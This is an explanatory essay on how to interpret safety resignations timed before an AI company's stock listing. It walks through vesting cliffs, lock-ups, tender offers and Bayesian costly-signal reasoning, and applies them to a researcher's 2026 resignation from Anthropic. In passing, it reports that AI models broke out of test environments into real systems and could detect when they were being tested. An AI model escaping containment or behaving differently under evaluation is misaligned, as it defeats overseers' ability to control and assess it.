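# Safety resignations before a company's public listing: what their timing shows about sincerity

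## What a resignation before a listing might show

A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is the first sale of a company's shares to the public, after which they trade on a stock exchange. A safety resignation is the departure of someone, not necessarily from a safety team, who publicly attributes it at least in part to concern about the safety of the company's products or conduct. Safety resignations and listings have recently come close together at Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make the artificial intelligence (AI) systems Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and soon afterwards Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described it as a $1 trillion public company losing allies who had helped to make it. OpenAI is preparing an offering. Staff at both companies hold shares, and several have left with public warnings about AI. When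 someone leaves this way shortly before a listing, observers tend to read the date as a clue to motive.

Commentators disagreed within days about what to make of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, took the surrender of his Anthropic shares as a sign that he was backing his words with his own money. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". This is the mildest form of the suspicion that they had cashed out first, and "presumably" marks it as a guess. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treated the warning as trouble for the share sale. Fortune (2026) noted the opposite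 suspicion, that talk of AI's threat to humanity is a way of making the products seem all-powerful. That charge predates Coxon's resignation. In June, days after Anthropic filed to go public, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

The same resignation can be read as cashing out, giving up a fortune, attacking the company or advertising it. Whether the person took money or gave it up is a factual question that depends on the terms of their shares, which are less obvious than most commentary assumes.

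### How employee shares work

Companies that have not yet listed often pay staff partly in shares, or in rights to receive shares later. The company grants a number of shares or units on a stated date, and the employee earns them by staying for a set time, a process called vesting. Someone who leaves normally loses whatever has not vested. Many vesting schedules start with a cliff, a minimum period of employment before any shares vest. The law firm Orrick (2026) gives four years with a one-year cliff as the market standard for startup employees.

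AI companies have been shortening the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff entirely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), and Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar change. Without a cliff, even someone who leaves early may keep some equity.

Suppose an engineer receives 4,800 units that vest over four years, with a one-year cliff and quarterly vesting after that. If she leaves in month eleven, she keeps nothing. At month twelve 1,200 units vest, and another 300 vest each quarter after that. If she leaves just after month fifteen, she keeps 1,500 units and loses 3,300. The cliff and the quarterly vesting dates determine how many units she keeps, and none of these dates need be related to the listing.

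Her choices with the vested part depend on the type of grant. An option is a right to buy shares, usually at a price fixed on the day of the grant. The holder generally chooses when to use it, as the law firm Goodwin (2023) explains, and so chooses when to pay the purchase price and any tax. If the company's shares have no public market, an employee who leaves may have to find cash for shares she cannot readily sell. The venture capital firm a16z (2016) proposed giving holders ten years to use their options, partly to help people who lack the money when they leave. In the same plan, it recommended that more of the grant vest in later years, to reduce the incentive to quit.

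A restricted stock unit is a promise to issue a share once certain conditions are met. The holder pays nothing for the share but owes tax on its value when it arrives, and an employee of a private company may be unable to sell shares to cover that tax. Many private technology companies therefore require both that the employee serve a set time and that the company list or be acquired before the unit expires. Lawyers call these double-trigger or double-vest units. They commonly expire after seven years, but Baker McKenzie's *Double-Trigger RSUs and the Question of the Seven-Year Term* finds no such number in the American tax rules. Those rules require only a substantial risk, judged at the time of the grant, that the company will not list in time.

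The important detail in interpreting a resignation is whether the leaver keeps units that have met their time requirement before the listing. According to Goodwin, most companies let the leaver keep these units, which turn into shares if the listing comes before they expire. Some companies require the holder to stay until the listing, and anyone who leaves earlier forfeits everything. Baker McKenzie adds that a company that has already begun definite steps towards a listing may need, for tax reasons, to apply the stricter rule to the units it grants from then on. Two colleagues who resign on the same day may therefore be treated differently, depending on when they joined.

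Suppose the engineer with 1,500 time-vested units leaves two months before the listing and the shares then trade at $200. Under the usual rule she receives stock worth $300,000 before tax, and under the stricter rule she receives nothing. In both cases she gives up the 3,300 units she had not yet earned. They would be worth $660,000 at that price, but she would have had to work almost three more years to get them. The fact that she left before the IPO isn't enough to determine which amount she received.

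A leaver who keeps units also bears the risk that the company never lists. Law professor Yifat Aran's *Regulating Startup Equity Compensation in the Unicorn Era* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes three cases. Airbnb listed in December 2020, just before its workers' units would have expired. At Foursquare, the units of more than 100 former employees expired in February 2022. The payments company Stripe raised $6.5 billion in March 2023, largely to prevent the same outcome, and let current and former employees sell shares without a listing.

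Stripe's case shows that staff can sell shares without a listing. In a tender offer, a private company arranges for its staff to sell shares to investors. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, reported one in which roughly 400 people, including former employees, could each sell up to $10 million of OpenAI stock to the Japanese group SoftBank. A person who resigns before a listing may therefore already be rich from the company's shares, or may have made nothing from them.

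Existing shareholders usually cannot sell freely on listing day either, because most companies impose a lock-up, a period after the listing in which holders may not sell some or all of their shares. The law firm Cooley (2025) says 180 days is still the standard but describes many exceptions. Snowflake released a quarter of the locked shares after 91 days. Unity Software and Allbirds let employees below executive rank sell up to 15% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Companies that release shares early also decide whether former employees may take part. Company policy also typically bars current staff from trading in the weeks before quarterly results.

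The expected listing date kept changing. When Anthropic filed its confidential papers at the start of June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described a listing by mid-August as possible. In September, Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* reported a target of mid-October. The shares began trading in the second half of November. An employee who had timed a resignation to the date expected in June would have left three months before the listing.

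### Sincerity, truth and the underlying disagreement

The terms of a person's shares can help show whether their resignation is sincere, meaning that they believe the concern they state and are motivated by it. A sincere concern can still be wrong, since people give up a great deal for mistaken beliefs. The person's underlying disagreement with the company about facts, risks or policy may also be narrower than their public statement suggests.

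A tester might resign, forfeiting a large grant, and say that her company's next model will help amateurs make a dangerous virus and that the company should hold it back. If she believes this but later trials show that the model gives amateurs no useful help, she was sincere but wrong about the model. Her managers might have shared her forecast and refused to wait only because they expected a rival to release something similar within weeks. In that case, they disagreed with her about whether delay would do any good, which neither her honesty nor the trials can settle. A colleague who repeated her words without believing them, hoping for a television career, would be insincere, but he would have been right about the model if the trials had shown that it did help amateurs.

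Forlini gave Coxon credit for surrendering shares and complained, in the same article, that he had offered no proof and no specific examples. Those judgments are consistent, because the surrender is evidence about what he believed, while the missing proof concerns whether his claim is true. Nolan reported that Anthropic's alignment science lead, who had not resigned, publicly said Coxon was correct about the danger, so their disagreement was apparently not about whether AI could kill people on a vast scale.

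Motive-based inference means drawing a conclusion about a claim, or about whether the speaker believes it, from what the speaker stands to gain or lose. It is more reliable for judging the belief than the claim. If the only evidence for a claim is a stranger's word, the stranger's interests are a fair reason to trust it more or less. Once there are test results or internal documents to examine, the interests of whoever pointed to them matter much less.

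### How much a date can change

Bayes' rule is the theorem in probability that governs how far an observation should shift a belief. Its odds form suits a contest between two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those an observer would give before learning the new fact, and the posterior odds are those to hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Write S for "the stated concern moved this person", N for "it did not", and E for the observation. Then

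P(S | E) / P(N | E) = [P(S) / P(N)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | N)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks a certain safety resignation is 60% likely to be sincere, which is odds of 3 to 2, and then learns that the person left in the three months before a listing. If 20% of sincere resigners and 20% of insincere ones leave in such a window, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.20 = 1, and the odds are still 3 to 2. Even a striking date should not change the observer's estimate if it is equally likely whether or not the resignation is sincere.

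Suppose instead the observer learns that the person left just before a large grant vested. If 10% of sincere resigners do this and 2% of insincere ones do, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds of sincerity become 7.5 to 1, and its probability rises from 60% to about 88%. Giving up the grant is a costly signal, an act that is evidence of a belief because someone without that belief would be less willing to make the sacrifice.

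The same figures apply to someone who keeps the grant. If 10% of sincere resigners and 2% of insincere ones give it up, then 90% and 98% keep it, a ratio of about 0.92. Keeping the grant therefore lowers the probability of sincerity only from 60% to 58%. Although giving up shares can be substantial evidence of sincerity, keeping them is almost no evidence against it, because nearly everybody does.

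If leaving before the vesting date lowers the odds of sincerity, then leaving after it must raise them, because the probabilities under each hypothesis have to add up to one. A critic who would call the early leaver a publicity seeker and the late leaver a profiteer, and think worse of both, is not using the date as evidence. Admirers can make the same mistake by thinking better of both. It is also easy to count one fact twice. "Before the listing" and "before the shares vested" may describe a single sacrifice, and multiplying by a separate ratio for each would then exaggerate its weight as evidence.

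In practice, nobody has the percentages, so an observer has to estimate them by asking when a person with a given motive would choose to resign.

### Motives and the dates they favour

If money decides the date, the person leaves just after a cliff, a vesting date or a tender offer, rather than just before one. The listing affects the date only if the share terms depend on it. An employee who keeps time-vested units after leaving has no financial need to wait for the listing, but one who must still be employed to collect them will stay, perhaps until the lock-up ends. Money also affects when people speak. A holder who expects a warning to lower the share price has a reason to keep quiet until she has sold. If a warning raises the price, as the advertising theory claims, the person to suspect is one who speaks before the listing and keeps the shares. Coxon was responding to that suspicion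 when he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

People concerned about their reputation have reason to leave before the company does something embarrassing or the listing makes its staff conspicuously rich, and to let others know about any sacrifice. Forlini observed that giving up the shares protected Coxon from being accused of profiting from what he condemned, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he would have more career choices than a week earlier. A sceptic can explain any forfeiture as an attempt to improve one's reputation, and is sometimes right. But this explanation gets harder to believe as the forfeited sum grows and the listing becomes more certain, because the person is then giving up something close to cash for a following that may not last.

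Someone who wants attention will resign, or at least speak, when reporters are already watching, e.g. around the filing, the publication of the prospectus or the first day of trading, or after an accident. According to the newsletter The State of AI, the calendar set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones, with Anthropic's public prospectus then expected within weeks. In an interview quoted by Gizmodo, Coxon said the response was "basically a question of timing", but he was referring to a run of incidents in which AI systems had broken out of their test environments. That explains why people listened, but not what he intended. A sincere person who thinks the public is in danger also wants an audience, so choosing a moment of high attention does little to show whether someone is sincere or seeking attention.

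Legal caution mostly delays speaking out. A careful employee resigns before saying anything, takes advice, and stays silent for as long as a contract lets the company sue her or take back her shares. She may also speak in generalities because confidentiality duties cover the documents that would prove her point, so vagueness is weak evidence that she has nothing to tell. Caution can also lead senior people to leave sooner. Under American securities law, directors and the executives who sign the registration papers for a listing can be liable to investors for false statements in them. An executive who doubts what the company is about to write about safety therefore has good reason to resign before signing.

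People who resign over conscience do so in response to events in the work, such as a failed test, a decision to release a model or the weakening of a promise. Vesting dates don't affect their decision, so some will, by chance, resign when leaving costs them a lot of money. The listing can itself be the event, if they believe that outside shareholders will make caution harder or that investors deserve a warning before they buy. But conscience can also lead people to stay for years while they still hope to change things from inside. Because a resignation over conscience could come at almost any time, its date alone can neither confirm nor rule out that motive.

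Most real departures probably involve several motives at once. An engineer may conclude in March that her company is reckless, stay until a block of her stock units vests in May, and publish her reasons in September, when a new prospectus has reporters reading about the company. She left because of her conscience, but she timed her departure for the money and her statement for the attention. She is sincere, because the concern moved her, and she is also self-interested. The alternative to S in the formula therefore has to be a person whom the concern did not move, since sincere and insincere people alike may have something to gain.

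## What Anthropic's share rules made it cost to leave

An Anthropic employee who cared only about money would have timed any departure in 2026 around the dates when she could earn or sell shares. She could have sold some in a tender offer early in the year and more from the first day of public trading in November. The company's filings in June and October made a listing more likely but did not allow her to sell any shares.

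### From the tender offer to the listing

On 4 February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a deal to let some employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion. The company was also discussing a funding round at the same valuation that could raise more than $20 billion. Press reports described the tender offer as open to current and former staff with at least twelve months' service. Under that rule, an engineer who had resigned in January after fourteen months could still sell shares, so the offer gave a reason to stay mainly to people who were about to complete their first year.

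Anthropic took its first formal step towards a listing on 1 June, when it confidentially sent a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Anthropic (2026) said the filing gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC's review, depending on market conditions. It had not yet set a price or a number of shares.

The public filing followed on 26 October. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still left the price and number of shares blank, so employees knew that a listing was close but not what their holdings would sell for. An amendment of 10 November gave a proposed price range of $70 to $78, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The range was unchanged in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),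 filed on 17 November. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and raised the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million.

Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of those shares. At $83 each, they were worth $1.96 billion, which fits the nearly $2 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports for the seven co-founders. Ordinary staff therefore seem to have sold nothing in the offering and had to wait for trading to open.

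Trading began on Thursday 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, described the offering as the largest on record. The shares closed at $88.30 on Friday, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An employee who sold at Thursday's opening price received 26% more per share than one who sold at Friday's close.

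According to company filings reported in Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026), employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Together these were worth close to $250 billion at the offer price. Cameron also cited estimates that nearly all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires on paper, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. These estimates come from a model, not personal records, but if they are even roughly right, two people who resigned in the same week could have had holdings that differed a hundredfold.

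The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, roughly three times the February figure. The price of a single share rose by less than that because Anthropic issued new shares in between, including nearly a billion in the offering. Even so, someone who sold everything in February would have made much less than a colleague who held on. That sale looked prudent in February, so an observer judging the person's motive has to consider what they could have known then.

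### The lock-up

For most of the year, staff could only guess at the lock-up terms. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering, and was also considering longer lock-ups than usual.

Reuters, relaying a report by The Information, wrote that Anthropic was also considering making all employees use preset trading plans to sell their shares once they were free to do so. Under these plans, called 10b5-1 plans after the SEC rule that governs them, an employee fixes the timing, amount and price of her sales in advance, which makes it harder to accuse her of acting on inside information. Usually only top executives and certain finance and legal staff have such plans, while most other employees may sell during set periods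 after quarterly results. Reuters described the discussions as continuing, with no known decision.

Someone who resigned in August or September therefore did not know when, or how freely, she would be able to sell her shares, so she can hardly have timed her departure to the final schedule.

That schedule allowed some sales much sooner than the usual 180 days, but it ran for about a year. The table combines day counts from EconoTimes with dates and share numbers from MarketWatch.

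| Date | Days after the prospectus | Shares that could become free to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 1 | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 27 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 48 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 62 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 76 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | Not fixed | 1.7 billion |

More shares then leave lock-up after each earnings report until none remain. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares Anthropic might still issue for options, restricted stock units and convertible notes.

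The first-day release applied to current and former employees and consultants, and to directors and officers other than the founders. It could not exceed 10% of the group's combined locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. These descriptions agree if everyone received the same fraction, but if Anthropic divided the allowance differently, some people could have sold more than a tenth of their holdings and others less. The December, January and February releases also include Class N shares, which are mostly held by Anthropic's strategic business partners, so the figures in the table overstate what staff could sell on those dates.

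Former staff, including anyone who had left in the summer with vested shares, could sell on the first day under the same cap as current staff. Neither EconoTimes nor MarketWatch reports a slower schedule for former staff on the later dates. The inclusion of former staff in the terms suggests that at least some people had kept equity when they left.

Current staff may even have had less freedom to trade in January than former staff, because companies customarily bar employees from trading before results. Anthropic's financial year ends on 31 December, and the releases of 5 January, 19 January and 2 February all fall between that date and the publication of the annual results. If Anthropic follows the usual practice, current employees could not use those releases without an exception from the company or a preset trading plan. The company's trading calendar does not normally bind former employees.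 They still cannot lawfully trade on important unpublished information they took with them, but that information goes out of date. Someone who left in September would know little about December's sales.

### What three more months were worth

The lock-up determined when people could sell, but the cost of leaving depended mainly on vesting. Suppose a researcher receives a $4.8 million grant that vests monthly over 48 months, with a six-month cliff. These terms are invented, and Anthropic's actual grants may differ. At the grant price, she earns $100,000 of stock a month, and the first $600,000 vests all at once at the end of month six.

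| She leaves at the end of | She keeps | Three more months would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Month 4 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Month 5 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Month 6 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Month 20 | $2,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Month 48 | $4,800,000 | $0 |

Once she is past the cliff, leaving three months sooner costs her $300,000 at the grant price. If she keeps her vested stock, the cost is the same whether the company lists next week, in two years or never. It shrinks only near the end of the grant, because she has less left to earn.

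The cliff makes a much larger difference. If she leaves at month four, she loses everything, but if she stays until month six, she has $600,000, so each of those two months is worth $300,000, three times the normal rate. The worst day to resign, financially, is the day before the cliff, which depends on when she joined.

By leaving at month 20, she loses $2.8 million of unvested stock, which would have paid for 28 months of work she will no longer do. Her real sacrifice is the difference between what she would have earned by staying and what she earns elsewhere, including whatever value she puts on her time.

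A rise in the share price can make that difference very large. Suppose Anthropic had made the grant when its shares were worth $20. The $4.8 million would then have bought 240,000 units, vesting at 5,000 a month. At the offer price of $83, each month's units are worth $415,000, and three months' are worth $1.245 million. If a competitor hired her with a new $4.8 million grant on the same schedule, she would earn $100,000 of stock a month at the new company's current price, $315,000 less than at Anthropic. If she went to a charity that paid no stock, she would lose $415,000 a month.

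A colleague who joined just before the listing, with a grant priced close to $83, would lose very little by moving to a similar job, unless she had not yet reached her vesting cliff. The early employee gives up more because the price has risen since her grant, though much of that rise may have happened while the company was still private. She may also have more vested stock to live on, making the loss easier to bear. Nobody can say how large a sacrifice any real forfeiture was, including the grant Coxon gave up in September, without knowing the grant date, the price on that date, the vesting terms and the person's next job.

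### The financially best time to leave

After the cliff, the financial incentive to resign just after a vesting date depends on how often the grant vests. With monthly vesting, a badly timed resignation costs the researcher at most one month's units, or $100,000 at the grant price, so she gains little by planning the date carefully. If the same grant vested once a year, resigning a day too early would cost her $1.2 million, and money would much more easily explain a departure just after the vesting date.

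A tender offer also gives employees a reason to leave soon after it, particularly if only current staff may sell. Anthropic's February offer reportedly included former staff, which weakens this reason but does not remove it. An employee with $2 million in vested stock and little in the bank may be unable to give up her salary until she has sold some shares. She may also doubt that the company will include former staff next time. Either concern would lead her to sell before resigning.

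The same need for cash could make her wait for a lock-up release, even though the release would still apply to her if she left. Under Anthropic's schedule, someone leaving for financial reasons would therefore more naturally go in the weeks after 19 November than in the weeks before. Anyone who needs to sell more than the first 10% has a similar reason to wait for the later releases. Financial reporters expected staff to get the money first and then leave. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff would go.

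By contrast, a coming listing gives an employee hardly any financial reason to leave before it. If she leaves, she stops earning stock and still cannot sell her shares sooner than her colleagues. She also may not be able to return if the listing goes well, whereas if she stays, she can still resign later if the share price is disappointing or the company postpones the listing. If the researcher leaves three months before the listing instead of three months after it, she loses six months of vesting, worth $600,000 at the grant price, assuming she is past her cliff and has at least that much left to earn.

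Resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 did not give a person any new chance to sell shares. She might already have sold some in the February tender offer, and she might have kept vested shares that she could sell in November, but she would have had both opportunities if she had stayed. This is evidence against greed as the reason for the timing, but it does not show that she left out of conscience. People also leave because they are exhausted, have a better offer or have fallen out with a manager.

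### When a listing changes the calculation

The largest exception is units that vest only if the holder is still employed when the company lists. Suppose the researcher's grant had this condition and she was at month 20. She would lose the $2 million she had already worked for if she resigned the day before the listing, but none of it if she waited until the day after. This would give her a strong financial reason to stay, so leaving shortly before the listing would be a costly signal. A company could also put a leaver's vested shares at risk by threatening to take them back, as OpenAI did in its exit agreements of 2024.

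This condition probably did not apply to most of the equity that Anthropic's staff held. By Cameron's figures, about three-fifths of the awards were options, which ordinarily vest with time alone. The first-day release also included former employees, which suggests the same. But neither fact establishes the terms of any one person's grant, and a person could have held only units that depended on the listing.

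Fear of a fall in the share price can be reasonable, but it is a weaker exception than it seems. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported in November that shares in the chipmaker Cerebras had fallen sharply in the six months since its listing, at the expense of employees who held on to them. But an employee who resigns does not get to sell any earlier, and only stops earning units that she expects to be worth less. If the researcher thinks the price will halve, three more months are worth $150,000 to her instead of $300,000, and by that measure she should still stay.

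Options can become worthless if the share price falls below the purchase price, and giving up unvested options then costs nothing. Few of Anthropic's staff can have resigned for that reason, because their options had an average purchase price of $2.91. The shares would have to fall more than 96% below their offer price before the average option became worthless.

A researcher who sincerely expects AI to cause a catastrophe within a few years may also put a low value on stock that vests in 2029. She would then see forfeiting it as a smaller loss than a colleague without that belief would, but that difference makes the forfeiture a costly signal of sincerity.

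Taxes can affect the decision too, although they more often favour staying. *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide for the company's employees from the wealth adviser Aspiriant, points out that options, restricted stock units and shares already owned can be taxed differently, and that timing can change how much an employee has left. Some option holders may owe the alternative minimum tax, a parallel American income tax that can apply to the paper gain when they buy their shares, before they sell any.

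Suppose an employee has 50,000 vested options with a purchase price of $2.91, and the company's shares are worth $50 before the listing. Buying the shares would cost her $145,500 and give her a paper gain of about $2.35 million. If that gain were taxed at 40%, she would owe roughly another $940,000. Many companies give departing employees only about three months to use their options. If she resigned well before the listing, she might need nearly $1.1 million to buy shares she could not yet sell, or have to let the options expire. If she waited until the shares traded and the lock-up allowed sales, she could sell some of them to cover the bill.

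In the opposite case, buying early reduces the tax because the shares are still cheap. But an employee can usually do that without resigning, so the saving is a reason to time the purchase carefully and has little bearing on when to leave the company.

Insider-trading limits are the exception, because avoiding them can be a reason to leave before a listing. Suppose an early employee's stock has almost all vested, with only $300,000 left to earn over the next three months. The lock-up releases $10 million of her shares in early January, but company policy bars her from selling until after the annual results, and the price falls by a fifth in the meantime, which costs her $2 million. If she had left three months earlier, she would have lost the $300,000 but could have sold in January, provided she no longer had important inside information. An employee in this position has a financial reason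 to resign some months before she wants to sell, so that her inside information has time to go out of date.

If Anthropic had adopted the proposal to put all staff on preset plans but exempted former employees, more people would have had a financial reason to leave. The benefit would still have been small for a recent recruit, who had little vested stock to sell and much more to earn by staying.

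American securities rules also limit how much stock directors and senior executives may sell on the open market in any three months, and the limit generally ends three months after they give up their position. For Anthropic the limit is at least 1% of about 7.7 billion Class A shares, or 77 million shares, worth $6.4 billion at the offer price. Probably no one except the co-founders, whose fortunes Cameron put at over $20 billion each, could have needed to resign to escape it.

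## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and, by his own account, left with no vested shares. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. He was not on a safety team. Gizmodo, citing Business Insider, reported that he had joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o there, and moved to Anthropic in 2026.

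*Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) traces his interest in the dangers of AI to his schooldays in Oxford, when he came across the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Will DePue, a former colleague, told the Wall Street Journal that Coxon was a "normal researcher". If the profile is right, Coxon was concerned about AI years before he had any shares to lose, and is unlikely to have invented the concern for his resignation. But he had also spent three years making models more capable despite that concern, so it can't by itself explain why he left in September.

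### His reasons

Coxon gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly, because both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and can make itself more capable. Nolan reported his view that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would behave as well. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), quotes later posts in which Coxon wrote that the final stage "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" and that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

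Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported Coxon's fuller explanation the next day. Coxon said that models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved and could now detect when someone was testing them. That problem and the pressure to win were together his breaking point. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He thought that his colleagues' fears of OpenAI and of China were sometimes excessive, and that they helped people justify pressing ahead.

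Coxon was therefore making a forecast about incentives and did not allege misconduct. Ian Krietzberg, a correspondent at Puck News whom Forlini quotes, objected that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public. That is a fair objection to the claim, but Coxon could still have sincerely believed his forecast, even if it was vague.

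His disagreement with Anthropic was also narrower than the posts suggest. Several colleagues, and then the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they largely agreed with him about the danger. They disagreed with him about whether a company that recognises the danger should keep building in the hope of behaving better than its rivals.

Events in the industry could explain why he left when he did. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced during the summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Someone who resigned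 over such events would probably have left in late summer whether or not Anthropic was about to list.

### The dates as they looked in September

Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their stock vests. He would therefore have started in early May, and his first shares would have vested in early November. Reporters then expected Anthropic to list as early as mid-October, about five weeks away, at a valuation that Nolan wrote could approach $2 trillion. On that schedule, Coxon could expect his first shares to vest three or four weeks after the listing.

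Anthropic listed on 19 November, at about $1.1 trillion, a week or two after Coxon's first shares would have vested. With hindsight, someone who wanted both money and attention should have resigned around 10 November, when he would have owned some shares and reporters would have been following every step towards the first day of trading. Nobody could have planned this in September, when it seemed that the shares would vest only after the listing. His sacrifice also has to be judged by September's forecasts of the share price, which may have been far higher than what investors eventually paid.

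In other accounts, Coxon spent less time at the company. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised by so definitive a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". paddo repeats a Daily Caller report that Coxon joined in July but also says he was there for four months, and both cannot be right. Because the length of his tenure affects how much he gave up, the table applies each version to the invented $4.8 million grant from the previous section, in which the first $600,000 vests after six months.

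| Start date | First shares vest | Wait remaining on 8 September | Stock gained per month of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May, by Coxon's account | Early November | 2 months | $300,000 |
| Early July | Early January | 4 months | $150,000 |
| Late July, if he had worked six weeks | Late January | 4.5 months | About $133,000 |

In all three versions, his first shares would have vested after mid-October, so the listing expected at the time would not by itself have brought him any money. But the later he joined, the weaker a signal his forfeiture is, because he would have had to work longer for the same stock. Four months is the best-supported figure, since Coxon gave it himself in an interview.

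How long he worked at Anthropic also affects how much weight his claims deserve. Someone who has trained models there for four months, or only six weeks, has seen little of how the company decides what to release. He has better grounds for describing what researchers believe, because he worked among them at two companies for three years.

### Why giving up shares is evidence

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of costly signals in a 1973 article, *Job Market Signaling*. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how much education the applicant has. In Spence's example, members of one group each produce 1 unit of value and members of another produce 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive group y but costs the more productive group only y/2, because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education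 and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group will not bother to study if

2 − y* < 1, which means y* > 1

and the more productive group will study if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

If employers set the requirement anywhere between 1 and 2, only the productive group meets it, so employers are right to rely on it even if the education taught nobody anything useful. A signal works because it is harder for one group to send than for the other. If studying were equally hard for both groups, either both would do it or neither would, and employers would learn nothing from the qualification, however hard it was to get.

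The same reasoning applies to a resignation before a vesting cliff. An employee who could earn shares by staying two more months will leave now if leaving benefits him more than the shares are worth. If he believes his work may contribute to a catastrophe, the benefits of leaving include avoiding two months of that work and starting to warn people sooner. If he cares only about money, leaving now has almost no benefit unless another employer is offering more, so he will stay even for shares of modest value. Coxon does not seem to have had a better-paid offer. According to Gizmodo's summary of his Wired interview, he said he might write independent commentary or join an auditing or transparency body.

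For a person who wants attention, B is the publicity he would lose by waiting. That loss could be large if Coxon expected public alarm over the summer's incidents to fade by November. His forfeiture is therefore much better evidence against greed than against a desire for attention.

Giving up the shares also made Coxon easier to believe, which would help him whether or not he was sincere. But he does not appear to have relied on it at first. Mills reported the forfeiture as a scoop on Wednesday, when Coxon's first post already had more than 115 million views.

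### What weakens the signal

The reports do not give the size of Coxon's grant. At the grant price, a four-year grant of $500,000 would have brought him $62,500 at the cliff, and one of $20 million would have brought him $2.5 million. A well-paid researcher might easily forgo the smaller sum to leave a job he disliked, but few people would forgo the larger one. In either case, Coxon gave up shares he had not yet earned, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to lose shares he had already earned.

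Coxon told Mills that he still has equity in OpenAI, where he had worked since 2023. If that holding is large, missing his first payment from Anthropic would have made little difference to him financially.

The OpenAI shares also give Coxon a stake in a competitor, which Nolan reported was aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion in its own listing. He seems unlikely to have attacked Anthropic to help OpenAI, since he criticised OpenAI in the same posts, arguably more harshly, and a ban on improving models would hurt both companies. The shares do more to undermine his claim that he has no financial interest in the alarm. He may have nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", as he put it, but he could still profit through OpenAI if talk of superhuman machines raises the value of AI companies in general.

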